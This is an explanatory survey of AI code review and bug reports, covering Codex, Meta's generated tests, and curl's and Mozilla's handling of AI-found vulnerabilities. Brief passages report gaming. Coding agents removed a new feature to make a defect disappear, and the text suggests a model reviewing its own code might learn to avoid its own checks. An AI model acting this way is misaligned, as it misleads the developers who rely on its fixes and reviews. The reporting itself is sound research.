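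The scoring may exaggerate the effect of the highlights. Students had two minutes per answer, and Nguyen and colleagues counted a timeout as judging the answer wrong. Timeouts therefore raised the scores on wrong answers and lowered them on right ones. The group without highlights was slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would widen both gaps in the table.

Taken at face value, the figures show that highlights raise readers' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on right answers and lower it by 17.4 on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an average gain of about 3 points, because the models they tested usually scored above 80%. Code reviewers are often less reliable. In Mahmud's test on Verilog, for five of the twelve models, fewer than 75% of objections named a real defect. If people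 respond to highlighted objections as they did to highlighted answers, quotations from those five models would make readers' judgements less accurate overall.

Source passages did not have this effect in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. People who saw them rejected at least as many wrong answers as those with the full article, and took less time. They also rejected more right answers, possibly because three passages did not always contain enough to confirm the answer. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the full article did best, although their lead over those with passages was not statistically significant.

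The difference between the two experiments may be due to how the evidence was chosen. In *HoT*, the model that wrote the answer also chose the highlights and presented them within its own argument. Irons and colleagues used a search program that ranked passages by the words they shared with the answer, without adding an argument. CriticGPT works more like the models in *HoT*, since it picks its own quotations and attaches a comment to each. None of these experiments compared the two ways of choosing evidence directly, but earlier work also suggests that the accompanying argument is the greater risk. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that, for claims ChatGPT explained wrongly, people judged 35% correctly after reading its explanation, 54% with retrieved passages instead, and 49% with no help.

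Evidence also has to be easy to reach, or people may not look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdict about a claim or do more research. Two evidence passages were one click away in the same window. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of the participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. This favours quoting the code next to the comment, as CriticGPT does, over linking to it. But participants in *Show me the evidence* used the passages less when they also had an AI explanation to read.

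Showing a source can affect trust even if nobody checks it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers, some with labels about sources or confidence. The labels slightly changed people's first impressions, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. A developer reading a false objection usually doesn't learn that it is false unless someone investigates it.

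In an experiment for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, either from scratch or starting from a review that GPT-4 had written or reworded. Those who started from such a review concentrated on the lines it pointed to, which may have led them to overlook problems elsewhere. They also saved no time, because they had to check whether the comments were right.

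## A code reviewer that can run the code at OpenAI

Running code can often show whether an objection to it is right, and some AI reviewers now run the code before they object. OpenAI built one of these reviewers into Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe how they trained it and how OpenAI's engineers responded in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). They drew on CriticGPT but considered it unsuitable for everyday use.

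The reviewer works on pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. Most earlier attempts gave the model only the diff (the lines added and removed), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look fine in the diff and still break something in another file. Codex can read the whole repository. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it compares the developer's stated purpose with what the diff does, follows dependencies through the codebase, and runs code and tests.

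According to *Automatic code reviews with OpenAI Codex*, a machine-written summary of an OpenAI video, when the model suspects a bug, it can write a short test and run it to see whether the bug occurs. In one example from the summary, a developer removed a setting from part of an editor extension's interface. The edit looked harmless in its own file but broke styling defined elsewhere, and the model found the connection.

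Running code lets the reviewer check more before it comments, but the developer may still receive only prose, which is not an executable critique. Trębacz and colleagues mention no requirement that a comment include the test or its output, and the video summary lists better reporting of evidence as a future improvement.

### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post comments that maximise

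P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The developer spends time verifying every comment, right or wrong, so the last term covers only further damage, such as an unnecessary edit or less trust in the next comment. The table applies the formula to invented figures, in minutes of developer time.

| | Bare comment | Comment with a script that reproduces the bug |
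|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is correct | 60% | 90% |
| Cost saved if correct | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of human verification | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 15 | 15 |
| Value | 36 − 20 − 6 = 10 | 54 − 5 − 1.5 = 47.5 |

Running the script makes the comment more likely to be correct, which adds 22.5 minutes of value. Passing the script on makes the comment quicker to verify, which adds another 15. A reviewer that runs the script but doesn't pass it on provides only the first gain, so its comment is worth 32.5 minutes.

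Verification can take much longer than 20 minutes. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the article, Trębacz (2025) recalls several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that Codex was right. If verification takes an hour, the bare comment in the table is worth nothing even if it is certainly correct. A correct but trivial comment can have negative value for the same reason. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of flagging a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

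With these figures, a comment without a script is worth posting if its chance of being correct is above (20 + 15) / (60 + 15), or 47%. With a script, the threshold drops to 27%. Evidence can therefore justify reporting suspicions that would otherwise be too uncertain to mention.

Requiring a script for every comment can still lose value. Suppose a reviewer would post 100 comments without scripts, 60 of them correct, worth 1,000 minutes in total. If scripts were required, it might produce them for 36 of the correct comments and 4 of the incorrect ones (a script can fail because it expects the wrong result). Those 40 comments would be worth 1,900 minutes, even though 24 real flaws would go unreported. If it produced scripts for only 18 correct comments and 2 incorrect ones, the total would be 950 minutes, slightly less than without the requirement.

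This calculation assumes that every flaw does the same amount of harm. In practice, the harm a review prevents is hard to estimate, and a few serious failures may account for most of it. In an OpenAI customer story, Brad Carter of the software-monitoring company Datadog says that saving time matters but preventing incidents is the stronger reason to use Codex for review.

### Training for precision

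OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall to get fewer false objections. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a noisy or slow reviewer, even if it could find many bugs. Users can shift this balance by telling the reviewer what to report, from only critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. Better models can improve both precision and recall. GPT-5.1-Codex, with repository access and supporting software, scored higher on both than GPT-5.

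OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses to train code-writing models. It wants these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms because no developer has to read them. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer what the author intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both purposes, because a model trained to pass an oversensitive check may write overly cautious or stylised output that would frustrate users. They therefore train the reviewer for developers as a separate task.

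Later test results fit the pattern of useful comments and low recall. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) scores reviews with tests instead of comparing their wording with a human reviewer's. Codex passed 20.1% with its default settings, and four review agents together passed 41.5%, although 84% of the agents' comments were useful. The paper attributes the low pass rates to a mismatch in what the agents look at, so these rates do not directly measure what OpenAI lost by favouring precision.

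### What the human evaluation found

OpenAI asked experienced software engineers to rate the correctness and importance of comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, with only the diff and a default prompt, made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. Comments by GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for review, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

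Trębacz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with repository access and the ability to run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than before, and dedicated training improved the results further. But they added repository access and execution together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. Reading the other files may have been enough for the broken styling in the editor extension. A simulation would have corrected the mistake about Verilog's shift operation in Mahmud's test, but more files might not have.

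Codex Security, a related OpenAI tool that searches for vulnerabilities, runs code for a similar reason. *Why Codex Security doesn't include SAST* explains that running code helps distinguish a possible problem from a real one. In *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI reports that the tool's false-positive rate fell by more than half during its beta test, but does not say how much of this drop came from running code.

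The engineers' ratings are uncertain too. Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they did not write and do not maintain. If a correct objection takes an hour to confirm, a rater with less time may well mark it as false.

Another experiment varied how much computation the reviewer could use. The test set contained problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. Writing a correct change can require a broad search, but one well-chosen test may be enough to show that it is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues report that further computation mostly reduced false alarms, but they acknowledge that the test set cannot show whether a newly reported problem is real.

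### Whether authors act on the comments

Codex reviews every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and by October 2025 it also reviewed more than 100,000 external ones a day. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had written entirely itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, but this leaves out comments that nobody reacted to.

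An independent study found a similar acceptance rate. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined AI review comments in popular Python projects and found that developers had marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved. Rates for other tools vary widely. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments.

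A code change does not prove that the comment was right. An author may believe a plausible false objection, or make a harmless edit because that is quicker than arguing. The author may also hand the comment to a coding agent, as OpenAI's engineers often do with Codex. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents GitHub Copilot's review comments on code without defects, and the agents edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. The comments may not have caused all these edits, since agents that had to review the code themselves, without comments, usually edited sound code too. Wynter's company sells a competing checker.

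A correct objection may still not lead to a proper fix. In another part of Wynter's study, the company's checker gave agents accurate reports of defects. When the checker's warning about deleted files was switched off, the largest model got rid of the defect by removing the new feature in 17 of 125 runs.

Developers also act more readily on comments that are easy to apply. They resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, well above the figure for Codex. But functional defects accounted for 89% of the resolved Codex comments and only 18% of the resolved Copilot ones, which more often concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Developers resolved 84% of the few comments that had no explanation, most of which were about surface matters such as documentation, formatting and names. They also resolved 75.5% of comments that included a code suggestion, compared with 64.6% of those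 that didn't. A reviewer could therefore raise its resolution rate by making smaller objections that are easier to apply.

Conversely, a comment that leads to no change may be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments from the three tools they compared. Developers accepted the comment without marking it as resolved in 114 discussions and postponed the work in another 25. They rejected the comment as incorrect in 67 and explained that the code was intentional in 112. These discussions may not be typical, because most unresolved comments received no reply.

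The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. Codex may make more false objections about its own code, or people may put less effort into revising code they did not write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. They watch this comparison because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and it might learn to avoid its own checks. But if the model misses the same bug when writing and when reviewing, it makes no comment, so the acceptance rate doesn't change.

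### Comments that cite a project's rules

Some objections require knowledge that a reviewer cannot get by running the project's code. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) describes an internal message named `rawResponseItem/completed`. If a developer changes `completed` to `done`, the code still compiles, but programs that wait for the old name stop receiving the message. Developers can now write such requirements in a file called `AGENTS.md`, and Codex can cite the relevant rule in its comment so that the code's author can look it up.

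In OpenAI's main test of this feature, Codex with the rules found 98% of the violations it was supposed to report, compared with 58.3% in the control condition. The tests also included safe changes that resembled violations, but Srikanth doesn't report how often Codex wrongly objected to them. Broad rules easily produced unnecessary comments, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow rules that also state what the code's author may safely do.

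### The risk of trusting a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review without objections as a guarantee that the code is safe. This mistake is more serious because the reviewer favors precision and so deliberately withholds some uncertain findings. Trębacz reports that people have already begun to rely on the reviewer in this way. OpenAI has seen fewer merged pull requests that later need bug fixes, but the article gives no figures.

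In July 2026, Srikanth still described Codex as an additional reviewer alongside tests and required approvals. By then, OpenAI's weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, leaving human reviewers less time for each one.

One OpenAI team had already made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines, all written by Codex in five months and directed by three engineers at first and later seven. Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the code until those agents have no more objections. Automated checks enforce the project's structure, but few checks can block a change, because the team finds that waiting slows the work more than correcting mistakes later.

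This arrangement removes most of the human effort of verification, but a false objection can lead to an unnecessary edit without anyone noticing. Lopopolo does not report how often this happens, and cautions that the team's results depend heavily on the tools and structure it built for this repository.

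## Failing tests attached to code changes at Meta

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write tests for a change that an engineer has just submitted. The system considers an objection only if one of those tests fails. Codex can run a test to check a suspicion, but its comment may reach the developer as prose alone. The paper also describes how engineers responded to the Meta system's first reports.

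Most test generators produce hardening tests. These pass on the current code, and a team keeps them to detect later changes that break the behaviour they check. A catching test fails on the change under review. Meta looks for catching tests that pass on the code before the change, which suggests that the change caused the failure. In a blog post, Meta (2026) says the reason for the project is the growing speed of AI-assisted development. Hardening tests need maintenance as the code changes, whereas a team can discard a catching test once it has dealt with the result.

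### Why a failing test may reveal no bug

Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery, waives this charge on orders of 50 euros or more, and always adds 10 euros for express delivery. An engineer submits a change titled "Free delivery from 40 euros". The new code contains two mistakes. It skips the express surcharge whenever standard delivery is free, and it waives the delivery charge only on orders above 40 euros, not at exactly 40.

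| Order | Fee under the old code | Fee under the new code | Correct new fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 euros, standard | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 euros, express | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 euros, standard | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The engineer meant to lower the fee for the 45-euro order. A test that expects the old fee passes on the old code and fails on the new code, but reporting that failure as a bug would be a false objection. The same kind of test for the 60-euro express order reveals a real bug. No test that passes before the change and fails after it can reveal the mistake at exactly 40 euros, because both versions charge the same fee at that amount.

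Becker and colleagues call any such failure a weak catch, and they call it a strong catch if it reveals a bug. A weak catch may not reveal a bug, so someone has to decide whether the new behaviour is wrong.

Sometimes that is easy, because a program that crashes or runs out of memory is wrong under any specification. Testing researchers call this the implicit oracle, and many security bug reports rely on it. But *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* points out that the implicit oracle covers only a narrow class of blatant faults. Any other behaviour is wrong only if it conflicts with what people intended, which Becker and colleagues call the general oracle. This intention is often vague and may be unwritten. If the shop had also decided to make express delivery free, but had mentioned this only in a meeting, the failing test for the 60-euro order would be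 a false alarm too, even though the code, the test and its output would be exactly the same.

Two changes to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, show the same problem in practice. Both are from *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025), which introduces a tool called Testora. After one change, a function returned 3.40760596444438 instead of 3.4076059644443806. The developer had announced an improvement in numerical precision, so the difference was intended. After the other change, a function that estimates entropy returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588. The developer had only meant to support more types of array, and the difference was a bug that reviewers had missed.

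Pradel labelled 164 differences that Testora's tests had exposed in four Python projects, and 139 of them (85%) were intended. A tool that reported every difference would therefore have had a precision of 15%. When GPT-4o-mini answered one question about the developer's intention for each difference, precision was 24% and recall 91%. With five questions, including whether the difference was noteworthy and whether the test used legal inputs, precision rose to 58% but recall fell to 60%.

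Finding differences has become the easier part of the task. *DiffTestGen* (2026) reports a method that exposed a difference in 350 of 439 pull requests, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. In 70 of the 350, Testora had found no difference, even when it generated more tests. Testora's classifier, applied to a sample of the tests from these 70, flagged seven pull requests as regressions (changes that break something that used to work), five of them correctly.

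### Two ways to generate the tests

Meta runs its system overnight on spare computing capacity. A risk model first selects the previous day's changes that seem most likely to cause a severe failure, because generating enough tests to find a bug takes a lot of computation. Two workflows then produce tests.

The simpler workflow, which Meta calls "dodgy diff", treats the new code as a mutant, a deliberately faulty variant of the old code. A language model then writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. In the shop example, a test for either the 45-euro or the 60-euro order would work. This workflow does not separate intended differences from bugs, so it depends on later filtering.

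The second workflow tries to work out what the engineer wanted:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, the title and the summary.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
3. For each of these risks, the system builds a mutant of the old code that contains the corresponding fault.
4. It generates tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant.
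5. It runs these tests on the engineer's actual change and keeps any that fail.

For the shop, the model might list the risk that the change drops the express surcharge. The system would then build a mutant, which is a copy of the old code without the surcharge. The test for the 60-euro express order fails on the mutant, so the system also runs it on the real change, where it fails again. The test for the 45-euro order passes on both the old code and the mutant, so the system discards it and avoids a false alarm. The method can catch a mistake that the model did not predict exactly, as long as a test for a predicted fault also detects the real one.

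To see how much these workflows added, Becker and colleagues compared their output with tests that Meta's existing generators had written without seeing the change. The table covers all 22,126 tests, of which only 2,432 came from the two new workflows.

| How the system generated the tests | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-products of hardening that happened to fail on the change | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not reported |
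| Any test that passes on the old code | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Tests that also cover new lines of the old code | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not reported |
| Tests that detect mutants of the old code | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Inferred intention and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Becker and colleagues conclude that workflows that take the code change into account produce about four times as many weak catches as hardening tests do. This holds for the two stricter kinds of hardening test, but the generator that only had to write a test that passed on the old code produced weak catches on 3.6% of changes, almost matching dodgy diff's 4.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from inferring the change's intention and risks.

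A weak catch is a poor indicator of whether a change is bad. In a separate sample of changes with a known outcome, the intention-based workflow had a catch rate of 17.0% on changes that engineers accepted and about 11% on those they abandoned, reverted or sent back for revision. The difference is small, and Becker and colleagues suggest it arises because accepted changes are more complete and so give a test more differences to detect.

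### Filtering out false alarms

Meta uses three automatic assessors to judge whether a weak catch reveals a bug. Each gives a score from −1 (very probably a false alarm) to 1 (very probably a bug).

The first is a set of rules that engineers derived from reading weak catches. Many false alarms came from badly written tests, such as those that used a faulty mock (a stand-in for another part of the system) or required the code to call a function a certain number of times, which can change without affecting the result. Other rules flag signs of a real bug, such as a value that flips from true to false although nobody edited the expression that defines it, or any change in behaviour when the engineer only meant to reorganise the code.

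The other two assessors give language models the test, its failure output, the code change and the inferred intention. One prompts Llama 3.3 70B to answer whether the failure is unexpected and turns the probability of its "yes" or "no" into a score. The other prompts several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to rate the likelihood of a bug as low, medium or high, and takes the median.

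Engineers at Meta also examined 600 weak catches by hand. Discarding those with the lowest language-model scores reduced human review by about 70%. More than 98% of the weak catches that the models labeled as false alarms were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure because almost all the weak catches were false alarms. They believe the filter discarded no real bugs, but they give no separate measurement of its recall.

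The three assessors agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance. On 531 weak catches, Fleiss' kappa was 0.01 for which ones were false alarms and −0.02 for which ones were bugs. Becker and colleagues suggest that each assessor may pick up something the others miss, but low agreement could also mean that some of the scores are mostly noise.

The researchers compared the scores with engineers' decisions to accept or reject the changes. For dodgy diff, all three assessors predicted bugs significantly more often on rejected changes than on accepted ones. Across both workflows, the Llama score indicated a bug in 57% of weak catches on rejected changes and 43% of those on accepted changes. The evidence is weaker for the intention-based workflow, where only one of six comparisons was significant. Engineers' decisions are also only a rough measure of whether a change contains a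 bug, since people abandon changes for many reasons and accepted changes can contain bugs.

Using Llama 3.3 70B may have limited the filter. Meta used this model for the yes-or-no score because the company could get answer probabilities only from Llama models. In Mahmud's test on Verilog, Llama 3.3 70B was the least reliable of the twelve reviewers.

### What engineers received

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, people at Meta picked out promising weak catches and contacted 41 engineers by chat. Each message began by describing a difference in behaviour, such as an expression that used to evaluate to true and now evaluates to false, and asked whether the engineer expected it. Engineers needed to look at the test only if the difference surprised them.

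Eight of the 41 reports turned out to be bugs, a precision of 19.5%. After analyzing each case in detail, Becker and colleagues concluded that four of the bugs would have caused serious failures in production. In response to the other four, engineers added defensive code in two cases and abandoned the change in two. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the precision runs from about 10% to 34%. People also chose which weak catches to report, so a fully automatic system might do worse.

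The trial produced about four false alarms for every real bug, a precision well below what Meta's own researchers had aimed for. *Harden and Catch* proposed at least 80%, or four real bugs for every false alarm, and warned, as OpenAI's researchers did, that engineers may abandon a noisy tool.

Engineers nevertheless reported that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, and Becker and colleagues considered the effect on their work negligible. If each of the 41 messages took five minutes to answer, engineers spent about 26 minutes per confirmed bug and 51 minutes per serious one. If each had taken an hour to investigate, as some of Codex's comments did, they would have spent more than five hours per confirmed bug. Precision is 19.5% in both cases, so evidence can make false objections much quicker to dismiss even when they remain common.

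The time a failing test saves an engineer depends on how easily the engineer can understand the evidence. An engineer can quickly tell whether a value should have changed from true to false. Becker and colleagues estimate that it typically takes orders of magnitude longer to decide whether some elements of a large data structure should have changed order. They therefore score a weak catch higher if an engineer could dismiss it easily. This scoring saves engineers time, but it could also keep them from seeing bugs with complicated symptoms.

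The figure of a few minutes per message also excludes the work of selecting the 41 cases. Two engineers, and later four, examined and cross-checked the weak catches, and Becker and colleagues do not report how long this took. In the trial, people reviewed weak catches before contacting anyone, and 33 engineers then answered questions about changes that turned out not to be bugs, although Meta describes the tests as needing human review only when they catch a bug.

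Asking the author whether a difference is expected makes the author the oracle. This is sensible when only the author knows what the change was meant to do, but an author who misunderstands the change may call a bug expected. *Harden and Catch* recommends counting every report that an engineer rejects as a false alarm, even if it was correct, because it took up the engineer's time. Precision measured this way may understate the share of reports that were correct. The trial also cannot show how many bugs the tests missed.

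### Writing the intention down

Researchers can estimate missed bugs on older open-source changes, because developers have since traced some bugs back to them. For *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 154 Python pull requests, half of which had introduced a regression. In their system, ORION, a language model lists the behaviours a change should preserve and those it should alter. ORION then generates up to 64 tests from the list and runs them on the code before and after the change. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a language model compares the remaining differences with the list.

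The table compares ORION with models that only read the pull request and with the coding agent Claude Code. The over-rejection rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| System | Model | Precision | Recall | Over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 18% | 6% |
| ORION | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% | 64% | 44% |
| Reading only | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 25% | 14% |
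| ORION | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 53% | 38% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 42% | 17% |

Requiring a test result did not reduce false objections here. With DeepSeek, ORION found 49 of the 77 regressions instead of 14, but it also objected to 34 of the 77 sound changes instead of 5. One likely reason is that ORION flags a change if any single test seems to show a regression, so each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. The recall figure is also overstated, because in 11 of the 49 cases two of the researchers did not both judge that the evidence even partially matched the regression developers had reported.

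The written list mattered more than the tests. When Fu and colleagues removed the list and had the model write tests directly from the code change, recall fell from 64% to 26% and precision from 59% to 44%.

They also ran ORION on 1,459 recently merged pull requests from four popular projects. It issued 28 warnings, nine of which they could no longer reproduce because the code had changed again. Of the other 19, nine looked like real bugs, and maintainers have confirmed eight. An over-rejection rate near 40% would have produced hundreds of false warnings, so the benchmark seems a poor guide to how often ORION issues warnings in ordinary use.

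A stated intention can also expose bugs that no comparison with the old behaviour would reveal, such as the shop's mistake at exactly 40 euros. The tool in *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) was built to find such bugs. It turns a pull request's description into assertions about how the old and new versions should differ. If a change should increase a function's result by 1, the assertion is `post_f(x) == pre_f(x) + 1`, which fails if the new version adds 2 or nothing.

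In one case, a developer changed the Python library marshmallow so that it would accept file addresses without a host name. The pull request did not state this aim clearly, but PatchGuru found it in a linked bug report. It then tested an address that began with `FILE` in capital letters. The old code had rejected such addresses and the new code still did, so a test that only looked for differences between the versions would have found nothing.

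On 400 pull requests, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, of which 24 (62%) were correct. Testora found seven problems with a precision of 32%. PatchGuru also found 12 bugs that Codex's code review missed, but it only handles changes to a single function. In seven of the 24 correct warnings, the fault was in the documentation rather than the code. A failed assertion can show that the code and its description disagree, but someone still has to decide which to correct.

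## Security bug reports with and without a reproducing case

Open-source maintainers receive AI-written objections from strangers, who lose little if they are wrong. Security reports are especially hard to ignore because each one claims that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Daniel Stenberg is the founder and lead developer of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. He has published detailed figures on the reports his project receives.

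### What unfounded reports cost curl

In 2019, curl began paying rewards for reports of genuine vulnerabilities, and by July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) counted about 5% of the 2025 reports as genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% as "AI slop". Three or four members of the seven-person security team looked at each report, and each person usually spent about 30 minutes on it, though sometimes up to three hours.

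One report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. Only one in every 20 reports described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent at least 30 hours checking reports for each vulnerability it confirmed. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report could use up all three.

Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025* that curl had received 140 reports so far that year, compared with 86 in all of 2024. The confirmed share had fallen from almost 13% to below 6%, and the team had found fewer vulnerabilities in total. Reports that Stenberg classed as slop rose from 6 to 28, but even without them, the confirmed share fell from about 14% to about 7%. Stenberg suspects that many of the other incorrect reports also came from people who had relied on AI.

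curl first tried to discourage careless reporters. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux and open-source software, Stenberg added a form on which reporters had to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee for each report, but thought this would be hostile for an open project. None of these measures would have made a report easier to check. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

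### Better reports, and more of them

The number of reports dropped at first. From March 2026, there were more reports than before, and they were much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at about twice that of 2025 and the share of reports confirmed at 15% to 16%, slightly above the 2024 level. Almost every report showed signs of AI use. In October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although his newsletter of August 14, 2026 mentions one reporter whom an AI had badly misled.

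Many reports now include a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the problem. Writing one used to be difficult for reporters, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. His guide for reporters asks for a reproducer that the team can run on its own. A reproducer helps show whether the problem is real, and developers can turn it into a test for the fix. If the reporter leaves it out, the maintainers have to write one themselves.

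In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in years. The report included a complete software environment for reproducing the problem, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

Better reports did not reduce the total workload. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work involved: verifying the claim, assessing its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug first appeared, writing a public advisory, and discussing all this with the reporter and the team. A reproducer speeds up verification and can help date the bug, because the team can run it on older versions. But most of the other work is needed only if the report is correct. OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment has no separate term for this work. curl refused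 all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. Since late October, it has handled less serious reports in public so that more people can help.

### Firefox bugs that arrived with test cases

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had previously tried using models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to audit risky parts of its code for possible vulnerabilities. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says these audits produced too many false positives to be used on a large scale.

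In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in Firefox. Three of its researchers reproduced the first bug before sending Mozilla a description and a proposed patch. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. After seeing a few more validated reports, Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each case, even if it was unclear whether a crash mattered for security. curl's maintainers had wanted reporters to check more before submitting, but Mozilla could ask for less checking because its engineers could run the inputs themselves.

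Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bug reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* (2026) counts 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. These also total 112, which suggests that nearly every report described a real fault. Mozilla says that the minimal test cases, which contain little beyond what triggers the bug, let its security team verify each problem quickly. Engineers began fixing the bugs within hours. Mozilla also told Anthropic that detailed demonstrations and proposed patches had helped it trust the reports.

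Mozilla then built its own system. It tells a model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and write a test case. The model runs the test, and the system dismisses any suspected bug that the model can't reproduce. With Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, this approach found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It does not report how many suspected bugs the system dismissed, or how many of those were real bugs that the model failed to trigger.

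As at curl, people still had to fix the bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

### Why a crash is good evidence

Programs written in C and C++ can read or write memory they shouldn't. AddressSanitizer, a testing tool, adds checks to a program's memory accesses and stops the program with an error report when it detects a violation. Deciding whether the violation is a bug is nearly automatic because it doesn't require knowing what the developers intended, which makes this a case of the implicit oracle.

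When a report includes a reproducing case, a maintainer still has to check that the fault is in the library, because the reporter's test program can crash by calling a library function in a way that the documentation forbids.

For a known bug, comparing two versions of the program helps to show whether a crash comes from that bug. Anthropic had tested its models on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities. A benchmark of this kind can require that an input crash the program before the official fix but not after it. If the input crashes both versions, the crash probably has another cause.

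A newly discovered bug has no official fix, but a proposed patch allows a similar comparison. Anthropic built tools that checked whether the bug could still be triggered after a patch. A patch can stop a crash by removing the feature that caused it, much as some coding agents in Wynter's study did to get rid of defects. Anthropic therefore also ran the project's other tests to see whether the patch had broken anything.

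A crash does not show how dangerous a bug is. Mozilla gives certain memory errors a high rating from the AddressSanitizer report alone, generally without building an attack. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort. This saves time and makes Mozilla less likely to underrate a dangerous bug, but some of the 180 bugs with a high rating may be impossible to exploit in practice.

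### Security flaws that cause no crash

Many vulnerabilities involve no memory error. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented only 14 of them (17%). If curl had accepted only reports backed by a memory-error detector, it would probably have rejected most of the other 67.

One of these flaws made curl accept a cookie valid for far too many websites. The program kept running normally, and accepting the cookie was wrong only because it broke the rules about which sites may share cookies. Similar problems arise when a program gives a user access to someone else's data, skips a permission check or uses weak encryption. A reporter can often still write a script that demonstrates the behaviour, but someone has to find the rule it breaks.

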